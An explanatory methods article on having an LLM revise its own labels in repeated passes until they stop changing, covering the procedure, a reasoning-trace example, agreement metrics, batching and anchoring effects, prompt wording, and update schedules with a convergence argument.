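# Revising an LLM's labels in repeated passes until they stop changing: method, gains and risks

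## What it means to revise labels in repeated passes

Revising labels in repeated passes is a way of classifying a set of related items with a large language model (LLM). The model first labels every item separately. It then receives each item again, with the labels it gave to neighbouring items, and keeps or changes that item's label. The passes continue until no label changes.

The method is appealing because many items are hard to classify alone, and the labels of neighbouring items can help. But the model produced those labels too, and some of them are wrong. There seems to be no controlled test of this exact method on ordered text, such as the successive sentences of a document. Most of the evidence comes from closely related methods, so it is important to define at the start what this one includes and excludes.

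### The procedure

1. Split the material into items, each of which needs one label (a sentence, a dialogue turn, a document), and write a definition for every label.
2. Run the first pass. The model labels each item in a separate call, with no other item's label in the prompt.
3. Choose the neighbours of each item, meaning the other items whose text or labels will accompany it when the model reconsiders it. In ordered text these are usually the sentences just before and after.
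4. Run a revision pass. For every item, the prompt holds the definitions, the item, its present label, and the neighbours with theirs. The model keeps the label or changes it.
5. Record every change, or flip, and update the labels.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until a pass produces no flips. The labels then form a fixed point. Some runs never reach one, so set a maximum number of passes as well.

In symbols, let xᵢ be item i, ℓᵢ(t) its label after revision pass t, and N(i) its neighbours. A revision pass computes

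ℓᵢ(t+1) = f( xᵢ, ℓᵢ(t), { xⱼ, ℓⱼ(t) : j in N(i) } )

for every i, where f stands for the model together with its prompt. At a fixed point ℓᵢ(t+1) = ℓᵢ(t) for all i. The correct labels appear nowhere in that condition, which is why a stable set of labels can still be a wrong one.

### A sentence that needs its neighbours

Reasoning models are LLMs that write out long reasoning traces before they answer. Researchers who study these traces often label each sentence by its function. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) prints much of one trace, in which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B works out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has.

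The running example uses three labels: planning, calculating and checking. Some sentences are easy to label, such as "Let me compute each term", which is planning. The equation 6 × 65536 = 393216 is harder because it occurs twice. At sentence 23, it is part of the model's first conversion of the number to decimal. By sentence 44, the model has two conflicting answers, 20 digits and 19 digits, and at sentence 46 it writes "Wait, let me check my calculations again." The equation returns at sentence 50, and at sentence 59 the model writes "That seems correct." Only the surrounding sentences show that the first occurrence is calculating and the second is checking, which in this example includes recalculating to confirm an earlier result.

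The same stretch of text shows why one revision pass may be too few. Sentences 50 to 58 are all recalculation, and a first pass that looked at each one alone would probably label all nine "calculating". Suppose each sentence's only neighbours are the ones just before and after it, and the model reconsiders all the sentences at once in each revision pass. In an idealised run, the first revision pass changes sentence 50 to "checking" because sentence 49 introduces a fresh conversion "step by step again", and changes sentence 58 because of the verdict that follows it. Sentences 51 and 57 change in the second pass, because each now has a neighbour labelled "checking". The correction reaches sentence 54 on the fifth pass, and the sixth changes nothing. A wrong label could spread from sentence to sentence in the same way.

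### Where the schemes put the line

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o label the trace with the whole text in the prompt. Even with that context, it tagged both occurrences of the equation as "active computation", although their eight categories include one for self-checking, which covers verifying earlier steps. Whether that is a mistake depends on the labeling scheme, and the published schemes differ on this.

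The eight categories are based on a list of six by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. That list includes labels for deduction, backtracking and testing examples, but none for checking a calculation. Venhoff and colleagues also used GPT-4o, and they acknowledge that it sometimes marked behaviours that were absent and missed others. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) reuses the longer list in nearly the same prompt, with a slot for the language of the problem.

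A second family of schemes starts from Alan Schoenfeld's episode theory, a 1985 account of how people solve mathematics problems, based on recordings of students thinking aloud. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned the theory into seven sentence labels, including Plan, Implement and Verify, and also gave each paragraph a label. If the model makes a plan while checking its work, the sentence is labeled Plan and the paragraph Verify. The repeated equation would presumably be an Implement sentence in a Verify paragraph, so there is no need to choose between the two labels. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added an Answer label and dropped the paragraph labels to make large-scale work simpler, which means choosing between Implement and Verify again.

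Under two newer schemes, the second equation would more likely count as calculation than verification. The labelling prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) restricts verification to "only the checking step", meaning the comparison of a finished result with a known condition. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) records checking mostly in the links between steps. Under its rules, the second equation would stay a Reasoning step, with a "support" link from the first.

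An LLM can tell from the neighbouring sentences that sentence 50 is part of a check, but whether that makes it "checking" depends on the label definitions. If the definitions don't cover this case, repeated passes may well settle on a convention that nobody chose.

### Prompts, gold labels and measures

An LLM works zero-shot when its prompt contains only instructions and definitions, and few-shot when the prompt also contains a few items with their correct labels. In few-shot work, the model picks up the pattern from those examples without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. A revision pass relies on the same ability, because the prompt includes the neighbours' labels much as it would include worked examples, except that no one has checked them.

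Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how examples and a detailed guidebook of definitions and borderline cases affected the accuracy of their sentence labels. With bare instructions, GPT-4.1 labelled 59.5% of sentences correctly. Adding examples raised this to 60.4%, adding the guidebook raised it to 67.6%, and adding both raised it to 68.1%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding examples to the guidebook lowered the score from 65.5% to 62.6%. These models are now old, but the finding that good definitions helped more than examples is still useful. It is better to write the guidebook before starting revision passes, because otherwise improvements that come from fixing a poor prompt may be credited to the passes.

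"Correctly" here means matching the gold labels, which are trusted reference labels that usually come from careful human annotation. Gold labels are themselves somewhat uncertain. In *ReasoningFlow*, two people independently labelled each trace. For a sentence containing the words "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X", one annotator chose Reasoning and the other chose Planning. They later discussed such disagreements and added their decisions to the guidelines.

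Accuracy is the share of items whose label matches the gold label. It flatters a labeller when one label is common. In a trace where 60% of sentences are calculation, a program that answers "calculating" every time scores 60%. Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two labellers kept their overall label frequencies but assigned labels independently of each other. The table shows an invented example with 100 sentences.

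| Gold label | Model: calculating | Model: planning | Model: checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 56 | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| Planning | 7 | 12 | 1 | 20 |
| Checking | 7 | 1 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

Observed agreement, from the diagonal, is pₒ = (56 + 12 + 12)/100 = 0.80. Chance agreement is pₑ = 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.48. Kappa is therefore 0.32/0.52, or about 0.62, well below the observed agreement of 0.80. The program that always answers "calculating" has pₒ = pₑ = 0.60, so its kappa is zero.

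When there are more labels and they are spread more evenly, the correction for chance agreement is smaller. On a held-out 30% of their sentences, Li, Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.805 and a kappa of 0.764 for GPT-4.1 with guidebook and examples, which implies chance agreement of only about 0.17. The same model with the same kind of prompt scored 0.681 on the full set. That gap is too wide to be explained by sampling variation, and both figures are best treated as rough. Lee and colleagues used a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, and found agreement of 0.885 between their human annotators on the type of each step.

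The last measure is calibration, which is how well a labeller's confidence matches its accuracy. If a labeller is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. Good calibration would be useful in a revision pass, because the analyst could let low-confidence labels change and keep high-confidence ones. But an analyst can't safely assume that a model is well calibrated. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) observed that PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

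### Voting, rechecking and labelling in order

The paper by Wang and colleagues is better known for self-consistency voting, which people easily confuse with revision passes because both put a question to the model many times. In voting, the model answers the same question repeatedly without seeing its other answers, and the most common answer wins. Voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The samples are independent, whereas the answers in a revision pass depend on one another by design. Voting therefore removes random slips but doesn't supply missing information. If the model saw only the bare equation from the trace, it would very likely answer "calculating" all 40 times. The two methods can be combined by putting each keep-or-change decision to a vote.

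The other closely related method is asking a model to recheck a single answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction, meaning correction without outside feedback. The model was prompted to answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again using that feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0% over two rounds. That result is now dated, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models and found that a second look corrects some errors and overturns some correct answers, with the wording of the prompt shifting the balance.

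A revision pass differs from intrinsic self-correction because it adds information about a sentence's neighbours. How much it adds depends on what the model was given in the first pass. If the model was given only sentence 50, the revision prompt adds the surrounding text and the labels of that text. If it was given the whole trace, the prompt adds only the labels, which the same model derived from text it already had. The procedure is then close to intrinsic self-correction, and results like those of Huang and colleagues and Zhang apply to it more directly.

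Much published trace labelling falls between a clean first pass and a revision pass. Li, Fan and colleagues give the model sentences in batches, along with the whole response and the labels already given to earlier sentences. Bogdan and colleagues ask for all the labels in one reply, so the model can see its earlier labels as it produces each new one. In both designs a label can influence only later labels, so the label of sentence 59 can't lead the model to reconsider sentence 50.

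Labelling sentences in order can work well. GPT-5 reached 86.3% accuracy and a kappa of 0.83 on the gold sentences of Li, Fan and colleagues. But it sometimes confused calculating with checking, labelling 89 of 1,148 gold Verify sentences as Implement and 86 of 2,666 gold Implement sentences as Verify. The study did not test whether going back over the labels would have fixed any of these errors. The cells of the paper's table add up to 7,799 sentences, though its text gives 7,067.

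### Older versions of the idea

Computer vision researchers were revising labels based on other labels decades before LLMs. *Scene Labeling by Relaxation Operations* (Rosenfeld, Hummel and Zucker, 1976) addresses pictures in which each object is ambiguous on its own but the objects' identities constrain each other. In the probabilistic form of the method, relaxation labelling, every object has a weight for each possible label. Each round updates all the objects in parallel, raising the weights of labels that fit the neighbours' current weights and lowering the weights of those that clash. Somebody has to supply the table of compatibility numbers that determines which labels fit.

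Julian Besag's iterated conditional modes, published in 1986 as a way to clean up noisy images, is closer in form to the LLM procedure because it updates definite labels. It goes through the pixels one at a time and assigns each the most probable label, given the recorded value at that pixel and the current labels of its neighbours. Using this rule as f in the formula above gives Besag's algorithm, except for the order of updating.

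Iterative classification extended the idea to linked records. *Iterative Classification* (Neville, 2000) describes a simple Bayesian classifier that labels related objects. Each inference changes the attributes of the related objects, which the classifier uses in the next round, starting with the more confident inferences. In a recent hybrid, *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026), an LLM supplies initial labels for some nodes of a graph, and a neural network trained on those labels then revises them. Overwriting a label requires stronger support from the neighbours in regions where the LLM is reliable.

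The LLM procedure replaces the compatibility table, the probability model and the trained classifier with one model and a page of written definitions. This saves a great deal of work and lets the analyst use distinctions that nobody knows how to express as numbers, such as the purpose of a repeated equation. However, unlike Besag's procedure, it is not guaranteed to settle. Each of Besag's updates either raises the probability of the whole labelling under his model or leaves it unchanged, but there is no such quantity to write down for an LLM.

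## Choosing the neighbours and writing the revision prompt

In relaxation labelling, someone had to specify how strongly each label supports or opposes another. An LLM doesn't need these values, but the analyst still decides which items can influence which, and how strongly, by choosing the neighbours and wording the prompt. These decisions start with the first pass, before any revision.

### Label each item alone first

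The first pass should be blind, with one item per call and a fresh conversation each time. The analyst should keep these labels separate from the revised ones, because overwriting them makes it impossible to count or undo the changes.

Labelling one item per call is expensive because every call repeats the instructions. It is cheaper to batch, putting many items in one prompt and asking for all their labels at once. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, gave eight commercial models 3,962 tweets that experts had already coded, in batches of 1 to 1,000. With batches of up to 100, six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy, and token costs fell by more than 80%. When sorting tweets by topic, several models became more accurate as the batches grew, possibly because the other tweets helped them place the boundaries between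 topics. Two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points with batches of 250 or more.

That is a good case for batching if accuracy is all that matters, but items in a batch could still affect each other's labels. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) counted changed decisions rather than measuring accuracy. Their tasks were rating the harm in social media comments, grading short science answers, and guessing the star rating of a review. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters labelled 2,000 items per task, first one per prompt, then 25 per prompt in three different random arrangements. The researchers reduced each label to a yes/no decision, such as "correct" or "not correct".

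Between 11% and 22% of the decisions on harm and grading changed from one random arrangement to another. Any change of prompt normally causes some instability, but renaming the item keys or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4% of decisions. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions between arrangements. Star ratings were much easier, and the smaller models changed only 2.9–3.9% of them. For example, Qwen3-4B graded the science answer "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance" as correct when the answer was shown alone, partly correct in two random batches and correct in a third. It gave its chosen grade a probability of at least 0.85 every time.

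Accuracy can miss all this. Let e_A and e_B be the error rates under two arrangements, and e_AB the share of items that are wrong under both. For yes/no decisions, the share that differ is

e_A + e_B − 2e_AB

If each arrangement gets 25% of the items wrong but only 15% are wrong under both, each is 75% accurate, but 20% of the decisions differ. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, batching barely affected how well the models separated the two classes on harm and grading. Their AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, changed by between −0.033 and +0.010.

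Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, found something similar when Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini chose papers for five literature reviews. Going from single papers to batches of 20 changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. In one review, Llama's F2 score, which penalises missed papers most, rose from 0.37 to 0.46 even though 85 decisions got worse and only 29 got better. Batching also made Llama include more papers in the four reviews where few belonged, and far fewer in the one where about half belonged. Batching may therefore move the share of included papers towards a middle value, but the study had only one balanced review.

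Putting the items one after another into a single conversation doesn't avoid the problem. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes/no questions after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, most of them with the same answer. The history moved the answers by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items the model was unsure about. Five exchanges had as much effect as fifty. Temkit interprets the shift as a pull towards the earlier answers, but the direction needs checking because the reported average is negative and the paper's formula should give a positive value for such a pull.

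None of this proves that labels from single-item calls are more accurate. Xie and Alanwar looked at the items on which a majority of fifteen batches disagreed with the single-item decision. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the human label matched the batch majority on most of those items. The reason to start with separate calls is that they keep the labels independent. A revision pass uses the neighbours' labels as evidence about an item. If the model produced all those labels in one batch, they have already influenced one another, and the revision pass counts that influence again.

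Prompt caching also weakens the cost argument for batching. Providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. In Xie and Alanwar's cost comparison, the shared instructions have S tokens, each item has L tokens, a batch holds k items, and cached text costs a fraction c of the normal price. A single-item call with caching costs cS + L per item, and a batch without caching costs S/k + L. With a 2,000-token guidebook, 100-token items, batches of 25 and c = 0.1, the cached single-item call costs as much as 300 full-price tokens per item, and the batch costs as much as 180. Without caching or batching, the figure would be 2,100. These figures ignore output tokens and the cost of first writing the cache. Commercial providers cache the shared text only if it comes first in the prompt and exceeds a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens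 depending on the model.

### Pick neighbours whose labels carry information

A neighbour's label is useful only if it changes the odds on the item's own label. Take two equally common labels. Let h be the probability that a neighbour truly has the same label as the item, and q the probability that the neighbour's recorded label is right. Assume that errors in the recorded labels have nothing to do with the item. The recorded label then matches the item's true label with probability

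m = hq + (1 − h)(1 − q)

and it should multiply the odds on that label by m/(1 − m). With h = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the factor is about 2.8. With h = 0.6 it is only 1.3, and with h = 0.5 it is exactly 1, however accurate the neighbours' labels are. Suppose the model is 70% sure that a sentence is calculating, and one neighbour has the label "checking". A careful reasoner would drop to 45% in the first case, which is enough for a flip, but only to 65% in the second.

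The tendency of linked items to share a label is called homophily. An analyst can estimate it from a gold-labelled sample by comparing the share of neighbouring pairs that have the same label with the share expected by chance. If labels were distributed at random among the items, the expected share would be the sum of the squared label frequencies. For labels with frequencies of 60%, 20% and 20%, that is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, so a sample in which 45% of neighbouring pairs match would give almost no reason to copy a neighbour.

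Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on LLM-based Node Classification Algorithms*, tested how information about an item's neighbours affects its classification. They used four networks where links connect research papers, web pages, products or social media users, and compared three prompts for GPT-4o, with no training examples. The first prompt contained only the item's text, and the second added information about its neighbours. With the third, the model first summarised the neighbours and then used the summary to classify the item.

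| Network | Linked pairs with the same label | Item only | With neighbours | With summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 82.5% | 68.1% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| Photo (products) | 78.5% | 64.0% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| WikiCS (web pages) | 68.7% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Instagram (users) | 63.4% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 45.0% |

The last three columns give accuracy. Neighbours helped most on the two networks where linked items usually share a label, and they hurt on Instagram, where linked items do so least often. Homophily isn't the whole explanation, though. With LLaMA-8B, a much weaker model, neighbours again helped on every network except Instagram, but WikiCS gained more than Cora. Photo gained more than Cora with both models, even though a slightly smaller share of its linked pairs have matching labels. The prompts used the neighbours' text rather than labels the model had assigned earlier,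 so these results are evidence about choosing neighbours but don't test repeated passes.

For ordered text, the obvious neighbours are the adjacent sentences. In the running example, they work well in the middle of the recalculation, where sentences 50 to 58 all belong to the same check. They work badly at its edges and around labels that tend to occur only once at a time. For example, "Let me compute each term" is a planning sentence followed by calculations. A model that assumed adjacent sentences share a label would wrongly change its label to "calculating". The prompt should leave the model free to use the pattern here, where the plan comes before the calculations.

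Links can connect items that aren't adjacent. Citations and replies in a discussion thread are already recorded, but for reasoning traces somebody has to infer the links. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o list, for every sentence, the earlier sentences it depends on. Such a list could connect sentence 50 directly to the remark at sentence 46 that starts the check. The links run only backwards, so an analyst would have to use them in both directions for sentence 59 ("That seems correct.") to count as a neighbour of the calculations it confirms.

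These links may also be unreliable. GPT-4o wrote them in the same reply as the labels, following instructions to be "conservative" about dependencies and, later in the prompt, to be "as comprehensive as possible". It also had to include a path from the earlier sentences to the final answer, and could have done so by adding a link where no dependency exists.

Choosing neighbours by similarity of meaning is the riskiest option in this example, because the closest match to sentence 50 is sentence 23, which contains the same equation but should have a different label. Similar neighbours are more useful when the text alone determines the label, as with the topic of a document. In those tasks they can help a model label borderline cases consistently, but they can also lead it to repeat the same mistake.

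Randomly chosen neighbours give the model no specific information about the item being relabelled, though they may show it the range of material, as they perhaps did for the tweet topics. They are most useful in a single revision pass that serves as a baseline for the number and accuracy of label flips. If deliberately chosen neighbours cause no more flips than random ones, and the flips are no more accurate, the model is probably responding to the presence of other items and not to their content.

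A small neighbourhood doesn't remove that background effect. With only five items in a prompt, the models that Xie and Alanwar tested already gave 9–16% of the harm and grading items a different decision from the one they gave them alone. Order matters as well. On an underlying scale of scores, the order of the other items accounted for 42–69% of the difference between random arrangements, more than any other factor. It is therefore worth fixing each item's neighbours and the order in which they appear, and using both unchanged in every pass. Text order is the natural choice for a trace. (The order in which the items themselves get their updates is a separate question, which belongs with running the passes.)

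### Text, labels or both

The text of neighbouring sentences is more reliable evidence than their labels, which may be wrong. The words "step by step again" in sentence 49 show that sentence 50 is part of a check, whatever label sentence 49 has. Sentence 54 has only more recalculation on either side, so the evidence that it is part of a check has to spread inward from the edges of the check through the labels.

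A wider window of text would solve the same problem directly. If the prompt for sentence 54 includes sentences 46 to 59, the model can read both the opening of the check and the verdict on it. It then doesn't need labels from other sentences, and a wrong label is less likely to spread. Including labels is most useful when the relevant text won't fit in the prompt, or when the model would otherwise have to repeat the work behind an earlier judgement.

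Xie and Alanwar measured the influence of text and labels separately. They stopped the model just before it labelled a target item, then swapped in either the earlier labels or the other items' texts from a different batch. On harm and grading, replacing only the earlier labels changed 7–23% of the decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9–26%. A model's own labels can therefore influence its decisions even when every text stays the same. Replacing both changed 9–22%, so the two influences don't simply add up. The model was less certain when the labels didn't belong to the texts than when both were original or both were replaced.

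They also replaced every neighbour's text with a dash while keeping the labels, and 12–41% of the decisions changed. This is the closest thing to a test of showing labels alone, but it is imperfect because the neighbours were random and a list of dashes is unusual input. Still, the result doesn't support leaving out the text to save tokens, and each label should appear directly beside the text it describes.

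It is easy to test whether the prompt should include the neighbours' labels or only their text. The test is to relabel the items with only the neighbours' text in the prompt, then compare the result with an ordinary revision pass on some gold-labelled items. If the two are equally accurate, the labels add no benefit and can spread errors, and a single pass with more context is simpler and cheaper. This comparison is most useful before any repeated passes, because much of the apparent benefit of revision could come from text that the first pass never saw.

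### Whether to show the item's own label

In the procedure as defined, the prompt includes the item's current label, and the model either keeps or changes it. Including the label makes the model less likely to change it, which prevents some mistaken changes but also some corrections.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked again, sometimes adding advice attributed to a second model with a stated accuracy. Overall, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". When the advice opposed its first answer, these rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%. Gemma never changed a visible answer when it received no advice or advice that agreed with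 it.

Gemma did not revise its confidence well whether its own answer was hidden or visible. Seeing the answer raised its confidence although it had learned nothing new. Opposing advice shifted its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify when the answer was hidden, and twice as far when it was visible. Agreeing advice shifted confidence by almost exactly the right amount. A neighbour's label isn't advice about the item, so these figures don't apply directly to revising labels. They do suggest that a model that can't see its own label may give too much weight to neighbours that seem to disagree.

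An LLM corrects fewer wrong labels when it can see the old label. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) studied 441 messages that an older classifier had sorted into three compliance classes, about half of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the wrong labels when it saw only the message. Telling it that it was revising made little difference (23.0%), but adding the old label and an attempt number cut corrections to 11.3%. The researchers also attached random wrong labels to messages that the old classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 labelled 167 of these correctly without a hint, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%) when that label was shown.

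Hiding the label can also introduce errors. With no label in the prompt, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 wrong labels but got 52 of the 219 right ones wrong. Adopting all its fresh answers would have lowered accuracy slightly, from 49.7% to 48.8%. The two sets of labels came from different models, and no experiment here measured what happens when the visible label is correct.

Showing the current label is therefore a reasonable default when the first pass is fairly accurate and a label should change only for a reason. Hiding it makes more sense when the first pass is poor. Hiding it also makes a fixed point more informative, because the model has to reach the same label again from the text and the neighbours, whereas a visible label may stay the same only because the model tends to keep what it sees.

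### The wording, line by line

The table gives a full revision prompt for sentence 50, in the order the model would read it. The current labels are invented, and braces mark text to fill in from the trace.

| Line of the prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|
| These sentences come from a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Choose the label that describes what one of them does. | States the task and limits it to one item. |
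| Planning: says what the solver will do next. | Restates the first definition, since a fresh call has no memory of the first pass. |
| Calculating: works out a value that the solver does not yet have. | Excludes recalculation from this label. |
| Checking: tests an earlier result, including by working it out again. | Settles the borderline case in advance. |
| Neighbouring sentences may have the same label or different ones. | Avoids any suggestion that the labels should agree. |
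| The current labels come from an automatic pass, and some are wrong. | Describes the labels truthfully and gives them no authority. |
| Sentence 46: "Wait, let me check my calculations again." Current label: checking. | Adds a linked neighbour that lies outside the adjacent sentences. |
| Sentence 49: {text}. Current label: planning. | Gives the sentence before, with its label beside it. |
| Sentence 50: 6 × 65536 = 393216. Current label: calculating. **This is the sentence to label.** | Marks the item and leaves it in its place in the text. |
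| Sentence 51: {text}. Current label: calculating. | Gives the sentence after. |
| Keep the current label of sentence 50 if it fits the definitions best. Change it if another label fits better. | Makes keeping an explicit option and bases both choices on the definitions. |
| Reply with one label, then the numbers of any other sentences that decided it. | Asks for one decision and leaves a record for inspecting flips. |

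The label definitions matter because, when two of them overlap, the neighbours' labels could decide between them by default. For example, the list that Bogdan and colleagues gave GPT-4o describes active computation as "performing algebra, calculations, manipulations toward the answer" and self-checking as "verifying previous steps, checking calculations, and re-confirmations". A repeated equation fits both. The definitions in the prompt above would make sentence 50 "checking", and an analyst who prefers the opposite convention only has to change two lines.

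The line about keeping or changing a label needs careful wording because small differences in how a model is invited to revise can affect its response. "Find the mistake" implies that there is one. Kumaran and colleagues used the milder "You can change your original answer if you want", which allows a change but gives no standard for making one. Asking the model to decide based on the definitions provides a standard, although no study cited here has compared these exact wordings.

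Warning the model that some of the neighbours' labels are wrong has some indirect support. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and revision data, its accuracy on messages the old classifier had got right was 74.4% with or without a wrong label in the prompt. But the same instruction didn't reduce the effect of an earlier score when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5. A revision prompt can't include that instruction, because it asks the model to use the neighbours' labels. The warning is weaker, so the analyst should test it on gold-labelled items before relying on it.

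Asking for one label per reply is based on an older result. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries on four qualities in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed less well with the experts' when it gave them third or fourth in the reply than when it gave them first. Both models are long outdated, but Xie and Alanwar's experiments on recent models support the same conclusion. The label comes before the sentence numbers in the reply for the same reason.

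The revision prompt is probably better without a line about how common each label is. Hida and colleagues tried the equivalent by telling the models what share of papers truly belonged in each review. In single-item calls, this changed 0.9–2.3% of Llama's decisions and brought no reliable improvement. In batches, it changed none of the 6,642 decisions. An estimated frequency would be less trustworthy than the true one they supplied.

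## Running the passes and deciding when to stop

Once the prompt and the neighbours are settled, the remaining choices are the order in which to relabel items and the rule for ending the run. Either choice can change the final labels, even if the model, the prompt and the first pass stay the same.

### Two update schedules

The simplest schedule updates all the labels at once. Every prompt in a pass shows the labels from the previous pass, so the calls can run in parallel and their order doesn't affect the result. In the pseudocode below, `ask` is one call to the model with the revision prompt, and `T` is the maximum number of passes.

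```
labels = first-pass labels
repeat up to T times:
    old = copy of labels
    for every item i, in parallel:
        labels[i] = ask(item i, old[i], neighbours of i with their labels in old)
    if labels == old: stop
```

The alternative is to update the items one by one, so that each prompt includes any changes from earlier in the same pass.

```
labels = first-pass labels
repeat up to T times:
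    old = copy of labels
    for every item i, in a chosen order:
        labels[i] = ask(item i, labels[i], neighbours of i with their current labels)
    if labels == old: stop
```

The update schedule affects how fast a change spreads. In the idealised run on sentences 50 to 58, updating all the labels at once took five passes to carry the label "checking" to the middle of the stretch. Updating them one by one from left to right would take a single pass, because sentence 50 would change first, sentence 51 would then have a neighbour labelled "checking", and so on up to sentence 58.

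One-by-one updates are slow because each call has to wait for the one before it. Updating in blocks, with no two neighbours in the same block, is a good compromise. If only adjacent sentences are neighbours, the analyst can update the odd-numbered sentences at once and then the even-numbered ones. No prompt in a block contains a label that another call in that block is changing, so the result is the same as updating one by one in that order, but each pass takes only two rounds of parallel calls. If each sentence has two neighbours on each side, three blocks are enough.

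### Five items, three outcomes

We can see how much the schedule matters by replacing the LLM with a rule simple enough to work out by hand. Five items are in a row, each labelled + (say, "checking") or − ("calculating"). Each item's own evidence is a number, positive if its text favours + and negative if it favours −. Each revision starts from the item's own evidence, adds 1.5 for each adjacent + and subtracts 1.5 for each adjacent −. The sign of the total is the new label.

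The first pass uses only each item's own evidence. The table then follows two revision passes with all items updated at once.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own evidence | +2 | −0.5 | +2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| First-pass label | + | − | + | − | − |
| Sum in revision pass 1 | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Label after pass 1 | + | + | − | − | − |
| Sum in revision pass 2 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +2 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
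| Label after pass 2 | + | − | + | − | − |

After two passes the labels are back where they started, so the run will alternate between these two sets forever. Items 2 and 3 cause this. Given the labels of the other three items, which never change, each of the two always takes the other's current label, so they swap labels when both update at once.

Updating the labels one at a time ends the swapping. From left to right, item 2 comes before item 3 and changes to +. Item 3 now has one + neighbour and one − neighbour, which cancel out, so its own evidence keeps it at +. The labels settle at (+ + + − −). From right to left, item 3 comes first and changes to − because both its neighbours are −. Item 2 then stays at −, and the labels settle at (+ − − − −). In a random order, the two outcomes are equally likely, because the result depends only on whether item 2 or item 3 comes first.

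So the same evidence and rule lead to two different fixed points, or to none, depending on the schedule. An analyst who ran only one schedule could not tell this from the final labels.

### Why one-by-one updates stop

One number explains all three outcomes. Write hᵢ for item i's own evidence and sᵢ for its label, as +1 or −1. The total score of a set of labels is

S = Σ hᵢsᵢ + 1.5 Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁

The first sum rewards labels that fit their own evidence, and the second rewards adjacent labels that match.

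| Labels | From own evidence | From adjacent pairs | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| + − + − − (first pass) | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| + + − − − (the other half of the cycle) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| + + + − − (left to right) | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| + − − − − (right to left) | 4 | 3 | 7 |

When one item flips and the rest stay as they are, only the terms of S containing that item change. Together, those terms equal the item's label times the sum the rule computed for it. The rule flips an item only when its label and its sum have opposite signs, so a flip turns a negative contribution into a positive one of the same size, and the score rises by twice the size of the sum. Item 2 flipped on a sum of +2.5, which raised the score from 5 to 10. Item 3 flipped on a sum of −1, which raised it from 5 to 7.

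A run of one-by-one updates can therefore never return to an earlier set of labels, because the score would have to fall. Five items have only 32 possible labellings, so the flips must eventually stop. In this example, every sum has an absolute value of at least 0.5, so every flip adds at least 1 to the score. The highest score of any labelling is 10, so a run that starts at 5 can contain at most five flips.

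Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, gives the general proof for Hopfield networks, a 1980s model of memory in which each unit switches on or off according to a weighted sum of the others. The proof uses a falling energy, which is the total score with its sign reversed. It requires symmetry, meaning that items i and j must influence each other equally, because otherwise the pair can't share a single term in the score. It also needs a rule for ties, such as keeping the current label when the sum is zero.

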